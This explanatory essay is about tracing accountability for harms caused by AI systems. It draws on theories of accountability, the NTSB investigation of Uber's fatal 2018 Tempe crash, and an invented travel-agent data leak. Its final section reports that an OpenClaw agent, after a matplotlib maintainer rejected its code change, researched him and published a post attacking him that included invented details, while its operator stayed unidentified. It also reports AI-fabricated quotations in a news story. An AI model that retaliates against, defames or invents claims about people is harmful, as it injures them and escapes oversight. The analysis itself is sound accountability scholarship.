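# Tracing who is accountable for what an AI system did

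## What does it mean to trace accountability for something an AI did?

Tracing accountability for something an AI system did means working back from an outcome to the people and organisations that must answer for it. Courts, regulators and accident investigators did this for other machines long before machine learning. AI makes this harder, mostly because several companies are involved in any one system, and because an AI agent can do damage before anyone checks what it is doing. An agent is a system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing files, as well as producing text. A small invented case illustrates most of the difficulties.

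A travel company uses an AI agent to answer its customers' email. A customer named Martin Hale asks for a copy of his booking. The company has two customers with that name. The agent searches the customer database by name, takes the first match and sends him the other Martin Hale's itinerary, which includes a home address and a passport number. The other Martin Hale finds out and complains.

The email alone does not show which system acted, because the travel company runs one agent for bookings and another for refunds, and both send from the same address. Identifying the system means identifying the particular model, the software around it and the settings in force on that Tuesday. Suppose the records point to the bookings agent. One company (the developer) built the language model, a second sells the customer-service product that contains it, and the travel company (the deployer) uses that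 product.

The travel company had instructed the agent in writing to discuss a booking only with the person who made it. But the agent's software permissions let it read every customer record and send attachments to any address, so the software did not enforce this constraint.

A support manager monitored the agent by reading twenty of its messages every Friday. The manager did this properly, but a Friday review could not have caught an email sent on Tuesday before it arrived.

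Tracing accountability includes asking who could have stopped the agent. The manager could get it paused by phoning the IT department, but nobody could unsend the message. A rule that a person must approve attachments would have given someone a chance to stop the message before it did harm, but the company had no such rule.

The earlier questions were mainly about facts, but deciding who is liable also requires a rule of law. Martin Hale, the injured party, will probably make his first claim against the travel company, which held his data. Whether the company can recover any of that money from the product's seller, and how much, depends on their contract. The local law determines what the model's developer owes to anyone.

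An accountability chain has five links: the system that acted, the constraints on it, its monitor, halt authority (the right and the practical ability to stop the system in time), and the liable party.

### Answering to someone

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed this narrower definition, which much of the writing on AI has since borrowed.

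Under this definition, if the travel company published all its agent's logs on a website, it would be transparent, but it would not be accountable unless a particular forum could question it about them. Some scholars dispute the clause about consequences because they think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without the power to formally punish anyone. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call an actor to account. Tracing concerns the mechanism, since a well-intentioned organisation may still be unable to say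 which of its agents sent an email.

Most actors face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The travel company may have to answer to a data-protection regulator, a court and its own board. Each will want different information and judge it by different standards, so an account that satisfies the board may be useless in court.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart invented a drunken sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". As Karin Boxer recounts in *Hart on Responsibility*, edited by Pulman, the captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. The courts found him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. The captain always said that the winter storms were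 responsible, but a storm can be responsible only as a cause.

Hart described a further sense of responsibility, the mental capacity to answer for one's actions. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, assume that people have this capacity and set conditions for each of the other four senses: causing an outcome, having a duty, deserving blame and being liable.

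They use a test for causation from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome. The test is deliberately easy to meet, and the search by name, the open permissions and the stranger's innocent request all meet it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which describes agents that acted against their owners' interests, raises the same difficulty about whether the outsider who made a request is at fault.

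On their account, a duty should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the means the person has, and compatible with the person's other duties. If the travel company announced after the leak that the support manager had been responsible for preventing leaks, that duty would not meet the achievability requirement, because the manager could not prevent a leak on a Tuesday by reading twenty messages on a Friday.

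Blame requires that the person caused the outcome, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, and fell short of a standard of care towards others. Liability has different conditions, which vary by branch of law. In negligence, the leading tort (civil wrong) in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty covers.

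An AI system can cause things and have tasks, but it cannot be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person. Porter and colleagues hold that it also cannot deserve blame, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Other philosophers give different reasons, such as its lack of consciousness or understanding. On any of these views, a trace that stops at "the AI did it" has established only a cause. There is a separate dispute over whether this can leave a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody qualifies.

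Porter and colleagues treat causing an outcome as necessary for both blame and liability, but sufficient for neither. For liability, the claim that it is necessary is a little too strong. *What's my role?* (2024), which uses the same four senses of responsibility, points out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible who did nothing to cause the outcome, such as an employer who must pay for an employee's wrong. An investigator who faithfully traces the causes may therefore still miss the liable party. Hearing "cause" as "culprit" also creates practical problems. NHS England advises people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues prefer to keep the word and distinguish the four senses, which seems right, since it is hard to see how anyone could learn from an accident without saying what caused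 it.

### Four barriers, in 1996 and since

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, who writes on the ethics of technology, warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She started from a simple account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. Each barrier makes some part of this harder to establish. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, re-examines how the barriers apply to machine learning.

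The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is to blame when many people built a system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the person at fault is typically the programmer or designer, while the person who directly causes the harm is typically the user, so nobody meets both conditions for blame. Machine learning involves more people at every stage. One group frames the task and collects the data, another picks and trains a model, and a third monitors it in use. Many teams also start from a model that many people at another company have already trained. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can address, not as something unknowable in principle.

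Nissenbaum complained that programmers had persuaded everyone to regard bugs as a natural hazard. Better debugging tools can make it negligent to miss a bug that was once considered unavoidable. Machine learning, however, makes errors easier to excuse, because a statistical model makes some even when it works as its builders intended. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate. Its makers can attribute any particular missed tumour to the expected 6% of errors.

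The same detector illustrates the scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Few engineers would say outright that the software is guilty, but they may treat its guaranteed error rate as a law of nature, even though people decided that 94% was good enough to release. Cooper and colleagues notice that the two excuses support each other. If a critic rejects the error rate as an excuse for one patient's harm, the maker can call that case a bug, then return to the error rate if the critic rejects that too.

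Ownership without liability means that software owners claim every right over their software but use the licence or terms of service to disclaim liability for the harm it does. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that some shift the blame to users. Their example is Tesla's handling of accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature.

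In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that no amount of effort will lower some of these barriers. No reform will make an AI system capable of feeling remorse or being punished, so if only the AI system is left to answer for what it did, nobody is accountable. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they wrote 20 diagnostic questions, such as whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, they found 17 of the 20 conditions the questions look for. OpenClaw is only one system, and they chose it partly for its autonomy, so the count is weak evidence about AI in general. They also think new rules or different incentives would fix most of the conditions, though better use of existing rules and incentives would not.

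### Using the chain before and after

A chain of accountability is useful both before deployment and after something goes wrong. Before deployment, the deployer can name who is accountable for each of the five links. This gets difficult when agents hand tasks to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains of delegation, where the user can't reasonably be expected to check the work of an agent several handovers away. It proposes a firebreak, a point at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Since an agent cannot itself be liable, the first option can only mean that a company accepts the liability, and the contract should name that company.

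*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes tracing accountability after harm as reconstructing decisions, identifying failure points and assigning responsibility among the participants. It recommends journals that record an agent's inputs and actions, along with every human approval and override. Scholars of government tend to regard this later examination as the core of accountability, which, according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, "basically takes place ex post" (after the event). But Bovens observes that people behave differently when they expect to be questioned later, and investigators can also use a list of names drawn up in advance to see whom to ask.

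Suppose the investigator of the Hale email reaches the monitor and finds a problem. The product had a feature that raised an alert whenever an attachment contained a passport number, and no one reacted on Tuesday. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

The link may have failed because the manager received the alert and ignored it, despite having the time and the means to act on it. In that case, the manager failed to perform a duty, and retraining, discipline or a better alert might fix the problem.

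It may also be that nobody was responsible for reading the alerts, because the travel company and the product's seller each assumed the other was doing it. No individual neglected a duty, so the fault belongs to whoever arranged the deployment without assigning the job. A similar gap exists when someone is named to the job but has no power to intervene. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility, and it can easily produce a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

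It may also be that no one can reconstruct the link. If the seller deletes alert records after a week and the complaint comes in after ten days, no one can tell whether an alert went out. This fault in the record-keeping also hides whether the monitor failed or never existed, so people may be tempted to assume a failure and blame the manager. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what agents do, notes that existing safety rules presume that someone can reconstruct an incident. When no one can, the duties that rest on that presumption are hard to enforce. In a similar case involving OpenClaw, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the Python library matplotlib who had rejected its proposed code, and for more than a week no one could identify the person running the agent.

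An inventory of safeguards can miss breaks in the chain of accountability. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives examples in which every safeguard exists but the chain is still broken: a checkpoint that covers deleting files but not sending messages, or a log of an agent's actions that omits the version of the policy that permitted them. The paper therefore traces a single action from permission to the victim's chance to contest it, and concludes that "the path breaks at its weakest missing connection."

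### Why chains break

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) represents accountability as a Markov chain, a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow has a probability that depends only on the state it leaves. The chain has seven states: someone delegates a task to an AI agent, a forum requests an explanation, the forum gets a response, the two sides debate it, the forum judges, the forum imposes a sanction, and someone updates the agent. Some arrows lead back, so a forum that can't yet reach a judgement can return to debate or ask for more explanation.

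The process can stall at any state. Schools in Houston rated teachers with a proprietary algorithm, and neither the teachers nor the school district could learn how it arrived at its scores. In Kun's terms, the request never got a proper response, and the teachers won in court only about a decade after the algorithm was introduced. A process that stalls late still fails, because in Kun's view, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Some states can be skipped, though. When outside auditors examined hiring software from the company pymetrics, they skipped the debate and the only sanction was publication of the results, but Kun still counts the audit as a success.

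A complete trace is less forgiving, because it needs all five links. The probability of getting through a series of steps is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Suppose an investigator can establish each link with probability 0.9, and that success with one link has no bearing on success with another. Then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

and the complete trace succeeds about 59% of the time. The numbers are illustrative. Kun puts no figures on the arrows, and the seven states are stages of a conversation between actor and forum, not the five links. But the arithmetic shows how a chain can be unreliable when every part of it looks sound. To complete nine traces in ten, the investigator would need to establish each link about 98% of the time.

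The result also depends on the assumption that the links fail independently. If a single missing log caused every failure, all the links would fail together and the trace would succeed 90% of the time. If no two links ever failed in the same investigation, it would succeed 50% of the time. Real cases presumably lie in between, since several links often rely on the same records.

Kun's backward arrows help somewhat. If an investigator gets a second, independent attempt at each link, the chance of establishing that link rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing the trace rises to about 95%. But a second attempt helps only if the evidence still exists, and the seller may have deleted the alert records by then.

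## What does a complete trace look like?

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had recorded what its sensors picked up and what its software did in response, and a camera inside had filmed the operator. From these records, the NTSB could establish which system acted, what constraints it was under, who was monitoring it and who could have stopped it, but it left liability to the courts.

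Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software and with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber was still developing the software, so it put an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for about 19 minutes.

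### What the software detected

The acting system is easy to identify in this case. All of Uber's 2017 Volvos used the same system, and the investigators could name the exact software version on board. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
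|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
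| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that she would stand still or move parallel to the car, and so be out of its way.

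Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation had become an emergency, which Uber defined as one where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a rate of change in deceleration of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, Uber's design suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the investigators it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over,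 but no sound or light alerted the operator when it began.

After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of what these rules cost. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *u* over a distance *d* still has a speed *v* at the end, where

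v² = u² − 2ad

At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60, so the car would have hit Herzberg at just under 8 metres per second, or about 17 mph, instead of 39 mph. Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it after about 21 metres, just short of her. Both results assume that the brakes reach full force at once, which real brakes do not. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit in force, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph even without the one-second pause, so removing the pause alone would have achieved little. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let the car brake to soften an impact, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

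The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising competing commands. Uber resolved both problems after the crash. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

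### The operator

Vasquez was the monitor and also had halt authority. She could take control at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and banned phones.

The camera showed that while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme for the whole trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the software's status, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it for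 19 minutes.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with a clear view of her under the streetlights, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Some accounts of the case describe a shorter time. 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* reported that Vasquez had less than a second to react, which is roughly the time she had left after looking up. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law-journal article, asks whether anyone in her place could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

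On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned her that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. Her response suggests that she relied on alerts, but an alert at the start of the one-second pause would still have come too late for someone who needed three seconds.

### The company and the state

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in every test car. The driver watched the road, and the other person sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet had made note-taking easier and one-person crews allowed it to run more cars. The driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or see the driver using a phone.

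Uber could have checked on its operators through the cameras in the cars, but supervisors rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The company had no safety department, and its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

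The constraints from outside the company were even weaker. A 2015 order by Arizona's governor required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies to send the state a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside. A car with an operator had to follow only the rules for ordinary traffic, so Uber never submitted an application or a statement. California, by contrast, required a permit that covered operator training and earlier testing under controlled conditions.

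The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, had no standard for automated driving and did not require emergency braking on any car. Uber therefore broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's emergency braking system. NHTSA invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but it did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator.

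### The official cause and the conviction

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine closely when it seldom fails. Arizona's transport department had overseen testing insufficiently. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly suggested impairment.

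In the rest of the report, by contrast, eleven of the 19 findings concern Uber's design, management or later reforms, and only two concern Vasquez's inattention. All six recommendations went to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of motor-vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

Prosecutors treated these parties very differently. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote to them that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and wrote eight months before the NTSB finished its report. She also sent the case back to Maricopa County for a decision on other charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen, because the crash video probably did not show it accurately.

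Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The order left open whether the offence was a felony or a misdemeanour. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) explained that she had pleaded guilty to an "undesignated felony", which a court can later reclassify. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no court decided what it owed them.

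The causal account and the legal result both put Vasquez at the center. The NTSB's evidence supports this, since she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. That also makes her an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. The causal account and the legal result differ over everyone else's role. The NTSB traced her distraction partly to Uber's poor supervision, but only she was convicted.

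Even the treatment of Vasquez differs in one respect, because the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, while she admitted to endangerment, a crime that does not include causing Herzberg's death. In Arizona, endangerment requires only that the defendant recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whereas negligent homicide requires that the defendant caused a death.

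The law did not require the two accounts to agree. The NTSB does not assign fault, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. A criminal court must decide whether the defendant committed the offence charged. At the hearing that 12News reported, the prosecutor argued that Uber had relied on Vasquez to be its "eyes and ears". Her lawyer answered, "There's responsibility involving everybody here," and named the state government, Uber, his client and Herzberg. The same four parties appear in the NTSB's statement of causes, but only Vasquez was a defendant.

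### Leveson's method

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for analysing accidents in which many parties play a role. She describes the method, called CAST (causal analysis based on systems theory), in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson treats safety as a matter of control, whereas many investigations look for a sequence of failures, each of which led to the next. In her view, an accident happens because nothing enforced some limit on the system's behaviour, such as a minimum distance between cars and people, and this can happen even when every component works as designed. The Tempe crash fits that description well, because no sensor failed and the software followed its rules throughout.

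Leveson calls anything that directs a process and receives information back about it a "controller". Driving programs, operators, managers and regulators are all controllers. Every controller needs a model of the process it controls, which is a set of beliefs in a person and stored data in a program. A controller with a wrong model will often do something harmful that would be reasonable if the model were correct.

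The analyst first states the hazard and the limit that should have prevented it, then draws the hierarchy of controllers, which Leveson calls the safety control structure. After establishing the events, the analyst works up the hierarchy from the bottom, asking at each level why the controls there did not prevent the loss. Finally, the analyst looks for poor communication between controllers, finds out how the structure changed over time, and recommends improvements.

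The NTSB used its own methods, but its report contains most of what a CAST analysis of the crash would need. The hazard was a test car hitting a person, and the limit was that the car should keep clear of anyone on the road, whether or not they were allowed to be there. The hierarchy looked roughly like this, with the highest level first:

| Controller | How it controlled the level below | What it learned in return |
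|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Vehicle standards, which did not cover automated driving, and voluntary guidance | Voluntary safety assessments |
| Arizona | Governor's orders and traffic law | No required reports on cars with an operator |
| Uber's managers and engineers | Software design, staffing, training and rules | Driving data, operators' notes and rare checks of video |
| Operator | Steering, pedals and the red knob | View of the road, the tablet and alerts |
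| Driving software | Steering, throttle and brakes | Lidar, radar and camera data |

For each of these controllers, an analyst asks what it was supposed to enforce, what information it had, what it believed, and why its action made sense at the time. The last question is meant to guard against hindsight, since anyone who knows the outcome can easily see what people should have done. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* list hindsight bias among the common traps in accident analysis, along with a narrow view of human error, a focus on blame, and "root cause seduction". Root cause seduction means settling on one cause, usually an operator's error or a technical failure, and overlooking management. According to the notes, an organisation may then keep having the same accident.

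### The crash, from the bottom up

The driving software was supposed to keep the car clear of obstacles, and its sensors gave it Herzberg's position for more than five seconds. Its model was wrong because the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A program has no reasons of its own, so explaining why its action made sense requires looking at the engineers' reasons. They had designed it to wait because they feared false alarms and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies.

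Vasquez was supposed to supply that protection. She had a clear view of the road but no alert until the last fifth of a second. Her beliefs are harder to establish, because she denied watching her phone. The NTSB's explanation is automation complacency. People are poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer, so 73 trips on the route may well have persuaded her that the car didn't need watching. This inference is plausible, but operators also said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had trained her for that hazard.

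Uber's managers were supposed to make sure that operators paid attention. They had hours of video that would have shown whether operators were doing so, and they already knew that some used their phones. They believed that the tablet had made the job manageable for one person. They also had a commercial reason for assigning one operator to each car, since it let them put more cars on the road.

Examining communication between controllers reveals a problem that is easy to miss when each is considered separately. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, but its engineers had not designed the software to account for jaywalking. The company therefore knew about the hazard and left it entirely to the operator. This division of labour might have been reasonable with two alert people in the car, but someone needed to check that they were alert.

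Arizona was supposed to protect people on its roads, but had arranged to receive almost no information about the tests. Its orders set stricter requirements for cars with nobody inside, which suggests that officials regarded an operator as a sufficient safeguard. NHTSA had largely left testing of automated cars to developers and the states. The city of Tempe belongs in the hierarchy too, because it designed the road. The median had signs against crossing there, but also a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

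Uber had removed the second operator about five months before the crash, when testing was going well. In a separate statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called this decision automation complacency too, on the company's part. Every remaining safeguard depended on the one operator left, so nothing else could prevent the crash when she looked at her phone. The engineers had suppressed emergency braking because an operator could brake, the managers had removed the second operator because the first could do both jobs, and the state asked for no safety plan when an operator was in the car.

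This kind of analysis leads to different remedies than a conviction does. Uber suspended testing the day after the crash and resumed it nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It left Volvo's braking on, changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also set up an independent safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but, as of November 2019, had not changed its rules, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

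### Does it spread the blame too thinly?

A common objection to this kind of analysis is that it finds so many causes that nobody seems to blame. When the engineers, the managers, the state and the federal regulator have all contributed, each can point to the others, and a company can describe a decision to save money as a weakness in the system. The Tempe case gives the objection some force, because the argument that everybody was responsible came from the defence, which stood to benefit from it.

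Leveson replies that CAST is meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, which she regards as a legal or moral matter outside engineering. Investigators who look for a culprit tend to stop when they find one, and people who expect blame tend to withhold information. If the investigators in Tempe had stopped after finding that Vasquez was distracted by her phone, Uber could have dismissed her and kept the one-second pause, the disabled brakes and the practice of using a single operator. Another distracted operator could then have had the same kind of crash.

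The reply is sound but incomplete, because it leaves open what a court or the public should do about the people the analysis identifies. CAST helps with this more than the objection implies. The analyst records what each controller was supposed to do, what it knew and what it could have done, which is much of the evidence that Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame require. The managers at Uber had a duty to supervise, cameras they could use to do it and 18 earlier violations as warning, and these facts make it easier to criticise them.

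The evidence is also stronger for some causes than for others. Measured distances and braking tests support the claim that an attentive driver could have stopped, and simulations and a track test support the claim that Volvo's system would have helped. It is much less certain that a permit process in Arizona would have prevented the crash, because officials might have approved Uber's plan. CAST does not rank causes by the strength of their evidence, but a forum deciding who should answer for a death can use the same evidence to do so.

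## Which system acted, and can the records prove it?

The investigators in Tempe could name the exact software version that drove the car because Uber owned the car and recorded what it did. An AI agent that someone runs privately may leave far less evidence. One example is the agent mentioned earlier that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month.

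The agent used the account crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub. It asked matplotlib to accept a change meant to make the code slightly faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the change was clearly AI-generated. The account's profile also had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which pointed to the agent software OpenClaw. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to vouch for any new contribution, so Shambaugh closed the request.

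On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information, and it presented some invented details as fact. Shambaugh responded the next day on The Shamblog with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). By then he knew the account's name and that its software was OpenClaw, but not who ran the agent. No company could identify the owner or switch the agent off, because OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers.

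The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, which looks like a person's name. A reader traced the name and the profile photo to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. The agent's own statements didn't help identify who had deployed it either. In one comment, it gave its own name, "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", as the deployer.

GitHub's public records were more informative. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used them to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. People don't work like that, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show what instructions the software had.

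### An anonymous operator

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates the attack to mid-February. The operator came forward about six days later but remained anonymous. According to the operator's statement, quoted on The Shamblog, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

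The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work. The operator usually answered its messages in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days.

The operator also released the agent's "soul document", a text file that set its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and not to be an asshole. It also included an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. If the operator wrote it, the attack was easier to foresee than if the agent added it later. A dated history of the file would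 settle who wrote the line, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He cited the speed of the research and differences in style as evidence for the first explanation. For example, the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight apostrophes. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours and could have made up the soul document. The odds are the victim's own judgement, though he set out the evidence for each possibility.

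The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which shows that whoever wrote it controlled the account, but not that the story is true. Outsiders could not check which model wrote the attack, what the soul document contained that day, or what messages the operator had sent, because the only available activity logs were GitHub's.

The same episode led to another error involving AI that was much easier to trace. A senior reporter at the news site Ars Technica covered the story using AI, which made up quotations and attributed them to Shambaugh. Ars Technica admitted the error, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. Those readers could complain to a named publisher, whereas Shambaugh had only a pseudonym to complain to.

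### Chains of delegation

MJ Rathbun seems to have been one agent with one operator. But in many commercial systems, a user gives a task to an agent, which passes part of it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent picks a tool, and the tool calls a service run by another company.

Suppose the travel company's bookings agent had passed the search for Martin Hale to a sub-agent that queried the customer database. The database's log would show an ordinary customer lookup by the sub-agent, but not that the bookings agent had asked for it or that a stranger's email had prompted it. An investigator could trace the lookup back to the email only if each step recorded which earlier step triggered it and passed on an identifier that later steps also recorded. If one company in the middle drops the identifier, the logs on either side may be complete and still impossible to connect.

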